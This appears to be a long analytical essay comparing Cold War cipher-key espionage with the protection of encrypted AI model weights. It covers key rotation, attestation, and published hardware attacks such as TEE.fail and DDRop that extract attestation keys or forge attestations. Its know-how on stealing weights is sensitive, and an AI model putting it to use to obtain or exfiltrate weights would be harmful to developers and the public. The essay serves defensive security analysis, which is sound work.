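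None of the signs pointed clearly to the ciphers. Soviet submarines might have improved because of stolen documents, or American analysts might have underestimated Soviet engineers. A calm reaction off the Soviet coast could have been policy. When the Navy investigated suspicious cases, it usually blamed careless talk or patterns that an observant enemy could piece together.

That explanation had a very good record. By 1966 it was clear that the North Vietnamese often knew about American air raids in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a group that included the NSA, and a team called the Purple Dragons travelled around the Pacific looking for the leaks. Boak writes that the team found American officials reserving airspace for B-52 raids through the international civil aviation system, which broadcast the reservations unenciphered throughout the Far East. It also found that notices at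 American air bases gave other pilots the times and places of strikes. The team traced about two-thirds of the cases it investigated to insecure communications. South Vietnam was full of enemy agents, but the team could never show that they were the main source.

In the most striking case, only about half of the unmanned reconnaissance aircraft sent over North Vietnam were returning by late 1966. The Purple Dragons suspected a voice link, protected only by a weak code, on which planners discussed the flights days in advance. Technicians replaced the code with a pair of KW-26 cipher machines, and losses fell sharply from the next day. A few months later losses rose again, and the team found that the enemy was recognising the launch aircraft by their call signs. New call signs helped for a few weeks. Speech encryption aboard the aircraft then cut losses from as many as two or three a week to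 one or two a year.

Investigators could reasonably conclude from this that when an enemy knew too much, someone had probably been transmitting without a proper cipher, and that installing the NSA's equipment would fix the problem. An official who had seen the drone losses fall overnight had little reason to suspect a KW-7 network.

The Purple Dragons' method might also have served as a test of the Navy's ciphers, but only if the Soviets had a current key and were willing to act on it. The Purple Dragons altered some messages on the drone link and watched what the enemy did. The Navy could have sent a false rendezvous over a KW-7 network and waited to see whether a Soviet ship appeared. But most of Walker's keys probably reached Moscow months after they expired, so no ship would have come, and the Navy might have wrongly concluded that the network was secure.

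### What the NSA could have known in 1969

Helmich and Christopher Boyce are the two Americans most often mentioned alongside Walker as sellers of cipher material. Their cases show that the danger was real, but neither was public when the NSA finished its reports on the Pueblo.

| Person | Access | Espionage | When the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Lee Johnson | Army guardroom of military secrets at a courier station near Paris | 1953 to about 1964 | April 1965 |
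| Herbert Boeckenhaupt | Air Force post in cryptography | under suspicion by April 1966 | October 1966 |
| Joseph Helmich | Army custodian of cipher material | 1963–64 | identified after 1974, arrested July 1981 |
| Christopher Boyce | contractor's communications vault | about 1975 to January 1977 | January 1977 |
| John Walker | Navy communications | 1967–85 | May 1985 |

Helmich was a warrant officer in Paris who went to the Soviet embassy in January 1963, when he had 24 hours to cover bad cheques he had written. Over the next eighteen months he sold the Soviets KL-7 manuals, parts and key lists for $131,000, flying back to Paris to deliver them after the Army moved him to North Carolina. He pleaded guilty in 1981 but maintained that the KL-7 "was really getting limited use", according to the New York Times' *Accused Spy Halts Trial to Plead Guilty* (1981). He had an obvious motive to play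 down the machine's importance. Rijmenants (2022), in *Joseph Helmich KL-7 for Cash Spy Case*, calls the KL-7 the cipher machine that American troops in Vietnam used most at the time.

The Army had good reason to suspect him in 1964. Thompson (2025) writes in *Former Army Warrant Officer Arrested for Selling Cryptologic Information (15 JUL 1981)* that his sudden wealth led to an internal investigation, and that he made excuses and refused a lie detector test. Rijmenants adds that he owned a house and two Jaguars at 28, and that the Army turned down his assignment to a communications security unit in Vietnam because of this episode. It sent him to a supply unit instead. In September 1966 it withdrew his clearance over his finances. But nobody established that he had sold keys until a source told the FBI in 1974 about a Soviet agent whose career matched his.

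The NSA had assumed the worst about the Pueblo's current keys because it could not prove that the crew had destroyed them. An official who applied the same rule to Helmich would have treated every KL-7 key he had held as lost, and would have had to ask how many other custodians were in debt. The Army therefore had the evidence in its files before 1969, as a suspicion about Helmich's money.

Boyce was still a boy in 1969, so his case cannot help answer the question about that year. According to Zeller's *L.A.'s True Spy Story*, the defense contractor TRW hired him in July 1974, aged 21, and within five months he was working in the vault that handled its secret communications. He sold material through a friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, who took it to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. By Boak's account, Boyce took part in at least a dozen sales that included keys and photographs of a cipher machine's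 circuits. Like Helmich, he could supply both the logic and the keys. Crime Library, retelling Robert Lindsey's book on the case, includes KW-7 material in his first sample, but a retelling is weak evidence for which machine it was.

Mexican police caught Lee by luck. He needed money for a heroin deal and turned up unannounced outside the embassy in January 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Palos Verdes altar boys grew up to be Soviet spies* (2025). The police thought he looked suspicious and arrested him with film in his possession. Boak used the case in 1981 to warn NSA staff that a cleared insider is a much safer source for an enemy than a break-in, since the insider takes the risks and can sell again and again. Ignorance may excuse the NSA's judgment in 1969, but its staff had this written warning four years before Walker's arrest.

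Other cases had come to light before the Pueblo's capture. Thompson's *Two Cold War Spies Arrested (5 APR 1965)* describes Robert Lee Johnson, an Army sergeant who spied for the KGB at the Armed Forces Courier Station at Orly airport near Paris. Military couriers carried cipher material as well as documents, so a spy at a courier station might have reached keys in transit. Johnson's accomplice exposed them both by confessing to his brother.

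A closer case is that of Herbert Boeckenhaupt, an Air Force sergeant who met a Soviet embassy employee at night in April 1966, while already under suspicion. Time's *The Faceless Ones* reported that his post at an air base in California gave him access to messages passing through the cipher machines. The FBI and the Air Force watched him for months. In October, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Boeckenhaupt v. United States* (1968), the Air Force decided in consultation with the NSA that he could not stay in his cryptography post, and arrested him. The court upheld his 30-year sentence on 1 March 1968, five weeks after the Pueblo's capture. Whatever he sold, the NSA knew at first hand, fifteen months before it lost the KW-7, that the Soviets were cultivating people in cipher rooms.

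Few known cases followed Boeckenhaupt's. According to *Counterintelligence in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, American authorities made only one espionage arrest between 1966 and 1975, and the FBI and the CIA barely communicated from 1966 to 1972. Walker was selling keys from 1967 onwards, and Helmich, who had already sold keys, was still free, but an official could have taken the lack of arrests as a sign that few Americans were selling secrets. Each man was arrested more than seventeen years after his first sale, so the number of known cases at any time was bound to be too low.

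The known cases allow a rough check of the invented rate of 1 in 100,000. Boak wrote in 1981 that the NSA had more than 3,000 cryptographic accounts, each serving tens or hundreds of locations. That suggests at least 30,000 people had access, and perhaps 300,000 if ten people worked at each location. Five known spies had such access over about twenty years (Helmich, Walker, Whitworth, Boyce and Boeckenhaupt), which gives a rate between 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 1.2 million per person per year. At those rates, the chance of at least one seller in a network of 2,000 people over 17 years is between 3 and 25 percent. An analyst in 1969 who knew only about Boeckenhaupt, and counted one case in ten years, would have got between 1 and 11 percent using the same range for the number of people with access. That estimate would have been too low, mainly because nobody had yet caught Helmich or Walker.

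## How encrypted model weights differ from encrypted messages

A developer who puts an encrypted model on hardware that someone else may seize is relying on the argument the NSA made in 1969, that a thief who takes the machine still lacks the key. The argument is as sound for weights as it was for messages, but in both cases the thief might get the key from someone else. A model also differs from a navy's daily messages as a secret, and most of the differences make a leaked key worse for the owner.

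### How the parts correspond

| 1968 | Encrypted weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Captured KW-7 | Captured server, phone or vehicle | The KW-7 contained no messages. The device usually contains the whole encrypted file. |
| Recorded traffic | Encrypted weight file | The Soviets had to record each message as the Navy sent it. A thief can copy the file on any day. |
| Key list | Decryption key | One line of a list opened one day's messages on one network. One key opens the whole model. |
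| Logic of the KW-7 | Encryption method | The NSA kept the logic secret as an extra protection. The usual methods for encrypting files are public standards. |

An eavesdropper in 1968 needed the cipher machine's logic, the key, a recording of the message, and the network and date it came from. A model thief needs only the encrypted file and the key, and doesn't have to know which key goes with which file, because a computer can try a few hundred leaked keys on one file in less than a second.

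The file is also easier to get than recorded traffic was, because it sits on every device that runs the model and often in other places too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, assumes that nobody can decrypt the weights without the key. The owner may therefore store the encrypted file with less protection than the place where the model runs, for example in ordinary cloud storage. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle, and it is reasonable as far as the cipher goes. But over a few years an owner should expect somebody to have copied the file, much as Boak's colleagues expected somebody to be recording every transmission. Once that has happened, the chance of losing the model is the same as the chance of losing the key.

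Encryption protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To answer a question, a model combines the user's text, converted to numbers, with its weights, and the processor needs the actual values to do the arithmetic. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet fast enough for AI models. A device running a model therefore has the unencrypted weights in its memory, and sometimes the key as well.

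A KW-7 was similarly vulnerable while in use, because the day's setting was plugged into its front. A boarding party that reached a working machine before the operator pulled out the cables could have read one network's messages for one day, whereas someone who gets into the unprotected memory of a running server can copy the entire model.

Confidential computing tries to prevent this by confining the plain weights to a protected part of the processor. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a separate key service holds the decryption key. The device starts its program in the protected area, and the chip produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the software it is running. The statement includes a public key that the program has just generated. The key service checks the signature and the software, encrypts the decryption key with that public key,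 and sends it to the device. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt the reply, so no employee has to see the key. This improves on the Navy's system, in which Walker could photograph key lists because his job required him to handle them.

How much a capture gives away depends on whether the device can fetch its key each time it starts. A server that loses power also loses the decrypted weights in its memory, and when it restarts, the key service can deny it the key. A phone or vehicle that has to work without a connection must carry its key. Anyone who captures one has both the encrypted weights and the key, protected only by the chip's defenses. The Pueblo also carried her key lists with her machines, but the NSA could order every other station to stop using those lists the next day. No similar order would protect the weights in a stolen vehicle, because the key stored with them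 would still decrypt them.

### One secret instead of many

Each message the Navy sent was a separate secret, so the Navy could lose some and still keep many others. The Pueblo's old keys exposed messages from November and December 1967, but could not decrypt any from October or the following February.

A model is a single secret, however large its file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 contain from hundreds of billions to a few trillion numbers. At one byte each, a trillion numbers take up about a terabyte. The key that decrypts them can be only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.

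An owner could split the file into a hundred pieces and encrypt each with its own key. This would help against an employee who can reach only some of the keys, for the same reason that the Navy later put its key lists in a safe inside another safe. It would not help against a thief who breaks into a running device, because the device needs all hundred pieces to answer even one question.

One advantage of the single secret is that its owner can use the key far less often. Every cipher room on a KW-7 network needed a new setting each midnight, while a model needs its key only when the program loads the weights, which may not happen again for weeks. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except at those moments. They also recommend logging every use of the key, which would show a request that nobody can account for, though no log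 could have recorded Walker photographing key lists.

The owner's options after a loss also differ. After losing a key, the Navy could at least change the plans that the exposed messages described. The harm from a stolen model comes from what the thieves do with it. The closest public comparison is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, developers who release weights permanently give up the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Other people can copy the file, pass it on and strip out its training to refuse harmful requests. A thief with the unencrypted weights can do the same, but may prefer not to share them.

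Thieves also need less labor to exploit a model than messages. Someone has to translate deciphered cables, sort them and work out what matters. Anyone with enough of the right processors can use a deciphered model immediately, and a hostile state probably has them.

### A new key and an old copy

When a key may have leaked, the natural response is to change it. The NSA did so within a day of the Pueblo's capture, and this protected every message sent from then on, because those messages were new secrets that the enemy had never held in any form. A company that encrypts its model under a new key is still protecting the same secret. The new key protects only copies made afterwards. Anyone who took an encrypted copy last month and has last month's key can still decrypt it and get the same model.

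Cloud services commonly use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The owner stores the encrypted data key beside the file. To open the weights, a device sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts it with the wrapping key and returns it. Changing keys usually means changing only the wrapping key, so the weights stay encrypted under the same data key.

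AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers that rotating a wrapping key does not re-encrypt anything the key already protects and "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key". AWS keeps all earlier versions of the wrapping key indefinitely so that customers can still open their older files, and deletes them only when the customer deletes the key altogether. To change the data key, an owner has to decrypt the weights, encrypt them under a new one, replace the file on every device and delete the old copies. The owner still cannot re-encrypt or delete a copy that a thief has already taken.

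Suppose an owner changes keys every month for five years, each key has a 1 percent chance of leaking, and an adversary collects the encrypted data every month. A navy sending messages can expect to lose 0.6 of a month's traffic out of 60 months, or 1 percent. A company protecting one model loses it if any key leaks, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. A single unchanged key with the same 1 percent monthly risk would also have about a 45 percent chance of leaking, so changing keys monthly gives the model no extra protection against a thief who keeps taking fresh copies.

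Monthly key changes do help against a thief who gets the file only once, if the owner destroys the old keys. The thief then needs that month's key, which existed for only a month, so the chance that it leaked is 1 percent. If the owner keeps the old key for the whole five years, the risk climbs back towards 45 percent. The protection comes from destroying the key, because no copy of the file will open once every copy of its key is gone. The Pueblo's custodian was likewise supposed to destroy the November key lists.

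### Five hundred devices

Suppose a company runs the same model on 500 devices. In one year an adversary captures 5 of them, and 10 decryption keys leak. These numbers are also invented.

If all 500 devices use the same key, the ten leaks are ten copies of that key, and any one of them can decrypt the weights on any captured device. The company has lost its model, and one captured device and one leak would have been enough.

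Now suppose that each device has its own key, and that the leaks have nothing to do with the captures. The chance that the first captured device is not among the ten with leaked keys is 490/500. For the second it is 489/499, and so on down to 486/496 for the fifth. Multiplying the five fractions gives about 0.904, so the chance that at least one captured device has a leaked key is a little under 10 percent, whereas with a shared key the loss was certain.

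But the losses add up as long as the model stays the same. If the adversary takes another 5 devices and 10 more keys leak every year, then after five years there are 25 captured devices and 50 leaked keys. Five times as many of each makes 25 times as many possible pairs, and the chance of a match rises to about 93 percent. A navy in the same position would also have more matches each year, but each would expose only the messages from the period when its key was in use.

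The 10 percent figure holds only if leaks are random, and Walker's were not. Someone selling keys can look up which ones the buyer needs. If an insider can see which key belongs to which device, one captured device and one well-chosen key are enough, and the chance of a match is 100 percent. An adversary who buys a key first and knows which device it fits can then steal that device.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that requires no captured device. An attacker takes over the administrator account of a company that keeps both its encrypted weights and its key service with the same cloud provider. The attacker uses the account to find the file and identify the key that protects it, then edits one access rule to give themselves permission to decrypt. The key service then lets them decrypt the weights. An insider in such a system needs authority over the key but may never see the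 key itself. Using 500 keys would not prevent the attack if the same account controlled them all.

Devices with separate keys may also still share the key that decrypts the weights. To avoid encrypting a terabyte 500 times, a company can encrypt the weights once with a single data key, then encrypt ("wrap") that data key with a different wrapping key for each of the 500 devices. Anyone who extracted the data key from one device could then decrypt the file taken from any other. To get the benefit in the example, the company needs 500 data keys and 500 different encrypted files.

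If a company puts the same model on 500 devices and encrypts each copy with a separate key, a thief who can read the plain weights from one device's memory still gets the whole model. The main practical benefit of separate keys is that the company can destroy a stolen device's key without disturbing the other 499 devices. This works only if someone notices the theft and the key isn't stored on the device.

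### How fast stolen weights lose their value

There is a good argument that this matters less for weights than for messages. AI models improve quickly, and open-weight developers give away models that match what the leading companies were selling a few months earlier. If a model as good as the stolen one will soon be free, the thief gains only a head start. The stolen model would then be like Boak's call for artillery fire, which is worthless once the shell has landed.

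Recent measurements of the head start range from three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with closed models on a combined index. The first public closed model with an equal score was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as level unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

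Keys copied on the Constellation took about that long to reach the Soviets, five months or so on average. If a thief had to wait that long for the key to a stolen file of weights, an open model might well have matched the stolen model, or come close, by the time anyone could run it.

The argument also addresses the concern about stored files. The NSA said in December 2026 that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Its advisory followed private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). One of them, Anthropic, had just published a new method that a future quantum computer might use to attack some of the newest encryption standards. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government offices said that recent advances in AI posed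 no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

Officials worry about adversaries collecting encrypted data to decrypt later because some of today's data could still do damage in ten years (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Few thieves would wait ten years for a model that was the best in the world in 2026. Ageing is therefore a good defense for encrypted weights against an adversary who hopes to break the cipher one day, but a poor one against an adversary who buys the key next month.

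The estimates probably understate the head start. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. It also says that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those out. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It adds that private testers may have used hosting companies that run the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

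The point about unreleased models matters more for theft than for measurement. Thieves who take a model before its release gain the usual lag plus the time the company would have held the model back. If the company held it back because it was dangerous, the thieves have the dangerous version, perhaps without the safeguards the company was still working on.

An average score can also hide the skills that make a theft dangerous. In AISI's July hacking tests, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI noted that this result could not show whether open models would match the large jumps two newer closed models made in April. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight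 models* put the lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index.

A hacking tool can do a lot of harm in six months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else has the same abilities. A thief would have those abilities as soon as it decrypted the stolen weights, while the defenders were still at work. Attackers may not need long. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Such an opportunity lasts only until the update reaches users, but a thief with a model half a year ahead of GLM-5.3 would have many of them.

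A model's age also has no effect on what it can do. Artillery coordinates stop being useful because the battle moves on, but a model that could write a working attack in June can still write one in December. By then, other people can do it too and defenders have had time to prepare. If open developers left a dangerous skill out of their models, by choice or because a government required it, those models might still match the stolen model's overall scores while the stolen model remained one of the few sources of that skill.

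Some companies train a model further on their own confidential records, and someone who questions a stolen copy patiently may extract parts of them. Open models will never reproduce those records, which may stay sensitive as long as diplomatic cables do. A thief can also search the stolen model at leisure for inputs that make it misbehave, then use them on phones or vehicles that still run it.

An owner can take advantage of ageing by replacing the model often. Old keys and files cannot unlock a newly trained model, so replacement limits the damage, as changing the daily key did for the Navy. If the company with 500 devices installed a new model with new keys every year, and the adversary's yearly haul stayed the same, the chance of losing any one model would stay near 10 percent, compared with 93 percent for a single model kept for five years. Replacement would help less if each new model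 were only a lightly retrained version of the last, because a thief who had the old model would already have most of the new one.

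## How the hardware and the keys for encrypted weights can be taken today

In the example of 500 devices, the capture of a machine and the leak of a key were separate events. But someone who holds one of the servers developers use today can sometimes get the key from it too. Following a key from the developer to a server the developer has never seen shows why.

### How a distant server gets the key

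Chip makers call the protected part of a processor a trusted execution environment. Intel's server processors offer SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. In each case the processor encrypts protected data before writing it to the memory modules and stops the server's operating system from reading it.

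Before a key service sends a decryption key to a distant server, it checks the server's attestation, a signed statement that identifies the server's chip and software. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains why the key service can trust this statement. The chip's maker builds a secret into each processor and certifies the signing key derived from it. When the server loads the developer's program, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code, and the chip signs the fingerprint along with the machine's security version. The key service checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer approved. If both are right, it sends the weight key in a form that only that program can decrypt.

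The program then decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. GPUs are separate chips, so they need their own protection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell GPU produces its own attestation, and the hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and between the GPUs themselves. These protections should keep the weights safe from the server's owner after the program decrypts them. Nvidia claims that a model runs at up to 98 percent of its normal speed with the protections on. If that is even roughly right, speed is no longer a good reason to leave them off.

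The key service never sees the machine. It trusts a signature, so anyone who can produce a valid one can ask for the key.

### Weights on other people's premises

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that developers may put weights on machines they do not own when they use cloud companies, run models in smaller data centers close to users, or serve customers who want the model on their own premises. For those customers, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers AI labs dedicated servers that the model's owner operates and verifies.

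Some leading closed models have already gone to such places. In April 2025 Google and Nvidia announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centers on Blackwell servers, with confidential computing to protect both the model and the customers' data. Google also offers Gemini for sites with no outside connection. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Neither announcement explained who would hold the keys to the weights.

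A site with no outside connection cannot reach a key service at the developer's headquarters, so someone has to bring the key, or a key service, onto the site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service, and only software rules protect it, that party can technically decrypt the weights. This may matter little at a weapons laboratory, which has armed guards and a government that wants the model kept secret. At an ordinary company, the customer's system administrators would be in much the same position as a ship's key custodian.

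A connected site has more choice, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

- **With the cloud provider that runs the model.** This is the most convenient, but the provider has physical and network access to the service, and could use it to decrypt the weights.
- **On a machine the developer owns.** This removes the provider, but the developer has to build a secure key service itself and connect it over the internet. A mistake in checking attestations would let an attacker substitute a program of his own.
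- **Inside the protected area of the server.** The hardware generates the key there, and the key never leaves. Some protected areas have no permanent storage, so the program has to stay running or lose the key.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND effectively requires the third arrangement for the most dangerous models. Under this arrangement custodians never have the key, so Walker would have had none to sell. But the key's secrecy then depends entirely on the hardware.

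### Attacks on protected memory

Researchers published three cheap physical attacks on that hardware in the autumn of 2025, and a fourth in September 2026. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it sends to the module, but the interposer can record the encrypted data or interfere with it.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
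|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | a machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, DDR4 | under €50 | data from protected servers; on SGX, power to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
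| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | the memory of a protected Intel machine; a forged attestation |

The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek and from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed it.

The attacks work because makers gave up some protection to cover more memory. Intel's older SGX, for personal computers, encrypted the same data differently each time the processor wrote it. Today's servers always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An eavesdropper who sees the same ciphertext twice at one address knows that the data has not changed, and can gradually build a dictionary of what each ciphertext stands for. In 1960, the KW-7's random start guarded against a related danger, the reuse of key stream. According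 to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the switch to repeatable encryption allowed Intel to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large model would not fit into 512 megabytes.

Chuang and colleagues carried out such an attack with second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy, although earlier estimates had put the equipment at about $170,000. Intel's checks rated the machine they attacked as fully up to date. With the attestation key they extracted, they could sign any statement about any computer. They then ran AI programs without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a different computer's attestation as their own. A developer's key service would have accepted this and sent its weight key to an ordinary server whose contents could be read.

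The researchers also extracted a private key from the protected memory of a computer on Secret, a blockchain network whose validating computers all shared one master key. The private key let them obtain the master key, and with it the secrets of the whole network. This is the shared-key case from the example of 500 devices, carried out on a working system.

The equipment for these attacks had to slow the memory down, which an attentive owner might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The board drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. The encryption does not reveal this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to copy a protected machine's memory unencrypted, then put the original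 data back so that the victim showed no sign of tampering.

Intel's optional, stronger mode, which checks the integrity of memory, would have prevented that theft but did not prevent the forgery. In either mode, the researchers could start their own virtual machine, overwrite its fingerprint with that of a trusted program, and obtain a valid attestation for it. The forgery is more serious for a developer because it can let an attacker have the key sent to his own machine without breaking into the one running the model.

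These attacks require control of the server's operating system as well as physical access to the machine, as Schneier (2025) noted about TEE.fail in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. That is an obstacle for a burglar in a cloud company's data center, but not for a customer who owns the server or a state that has seized it and knows how to run it. The researchers did not take a commercial AI company's weights, and they demonstrated the attacks on a server's main memory rather than the memory inside the GPUs, where most of a running model sits. But they did not need to read GPU memory, because the key to a whole model is one of the smallest secrets on the machine.

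### What a captured KW-7 could not do

Someone who captures a server may be able to use it to request keys, because the developer has set up its machines to identify themselves and receive keys automatically. The North Koreans could not have used the Pueblo's KW-7 to request next month's key list from Washington. The secret that identifies a server is inside it, and the 2025 attacks showed that an outsider can extract it.

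The NSA's argument still holds for a server that someone unplugs and carries off, if the developer learns of the theft and orders the key service to refuse it. The Pueblo's capture was public within hours, but someone who fits an interposer during a maintenance visit leaves the server in place and the service running. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-center staff, tampering during delivery and access compelled by governments as ways this might happen. The developer would then have no reason to cut off the server, because it would be as unaware of the tampering as the Navy was of Walker's spying.

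Sakurai proposes that the key service check who holds the machine as well as whether it is genuine. The organisation that runs a data center signs a certificate for each of its processors, containing the chip's unique identifier. Before releasing a key, the service compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation. A machine in an attacker's workshop has no certificate, and an attestation key stolen from it is tied to the wrong identifier. If a server goes missing, the organisation can cancel its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In tests, the check added about five milliseconds to each attestation. Intel and AMD have related schemes, though AMD's is intended for cloud companies.

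This is a good defence against an attacker who buys his own server and pretends that it belongs to a reputable cloud company, but a poor one when the developer distrusts the site where the server is kept. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If a developer has put its model on a customer's premises, the certificate proves that the server is with the customer, which the developer already knew. The certificate also wouldn't help with a captured vehicle or field server until somebody reported the capture.

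### What the makers promise

Intel does not claim to stop these attacks. In its explanation of WireTap and Battering RAM, it says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and "no integrity or anti-replay protection", against an attacker with physical access. Intel did not plan to list either attack as a vulnerability, and advised those who rely on its chips to understand how well the machines they trust are guarded. It kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), the notice it issued when that attack became public. AMD also regards physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and neither company intended to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

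Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and the researchers expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for new hardware to fix this, since Intel dropped its older, more resistant design partly because it was slow.

The makers' position is defensible, because they designed these features for cloud companies, which already guard their buildings, and Intel published the limitation in 2021. But it doesn't fit what some developers want. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the two highest of its five security levels, which cover theft by leading institutions with hacking skills, state-sponsored groups and the most capable states. The first condition is that the hardware must protect against physical attack.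 By Intel's account, its server processors do not meet this condition. A developer that needs this protection must add guards, locked cabinets or tamper detection, all of which depend on whoever controls the building.

The NSA designed the KW-7 on the assumption that an enemy would capture it, whereas Intel and AMD assume that an attacker will not get physical access to the server. Both assumptions are reasonable for the settings each maker had in mind, but only the NSA's covers equipment that an enemy might seize.

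### Flaws that need no physical access

Some attacks on protected hardware need only software, and makers can usually fix the flaws they exploit. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a dishonest cloud company read and change the memory of protected AMD machines and forge their attestations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's machine. AMD has issued firmware updates. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found five flaws in TDX, the worst of which let a server's owner take over a protected machine completely. Intel had fixed all five by the time they became public.

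An update helps only if the developer's key service refuses machines that have not installed it. Attestations include the security version for this reason, and Intel renews its certification after serious flaws so that others can tell which machines are current. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar risk in the developer's own software. If a developer replaces a faulty program but forgets to revoke its access to the key, an attacker can run the old program, exploit the fault and obtain the weights. Superseded programs and superseded key lists are both dangerous because people tend to think they no longer matter.

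The version check itself can fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan generation of server processors that extracts the secret from which a chip's attestation keys are derived. Someone with that secret could presumably sign an attestation that a machine was updated, whatever it was really running. An update cannot make a stolen secret safe again, so the remedy would be to stop trusting that processor.

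### Models on phones

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), by Sun and colleagues, was the first large study of how well phones protect the models they carry. The researchers examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 41 percent did not protect their models at all, so anyone could copy them out of the downloaded app. Among the apps that did use encryption or other protection, the researchers recovered models from 66 percent with fairly simple methods, by observing the app while it ran. These methods worked without breaking the encryption because each app had to decrypt its model to use it, and the researchers controlled the phone.

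These were small models for tasks such as recognising faces and bank cards, and app makers have had five years to improve. The difficulty remains, however, because language models are much larger. *SecureInfer* (2025) notes that protected areas often have too little memory and speed to run an entire large language model. Blackwell GPUs largely solve this for servers, but phones do not have them.

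*TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to run a whole language model under TrustZone, the protected mode of the Arm processors in most phones. The method protects the weights from an attacker who has taken over the phone's operating system. It does not cover physical attacks on the memory, since TrustZone does not require the phone to encrypt what it writes there. A developer could reasonably use it to stop a malicious app from copying a model, but it was not meant to protect a phone held by an intelligence service.

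Another approach is to keep a small part of the work in the phone's protected area and scramble the weights before handing them to its faster, unprotected processors. The scrambling pattern acts as a key. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) found that changing this key more often can make the model easier to extract, probably because each new key gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights to compare. An app maker who followed the Navy's habit of frequent key changes could therefore weaken the protection. According to the study, many companies also start from a public model and adjust it, and the public version helps an attacker guess the structure of the scrambled one.

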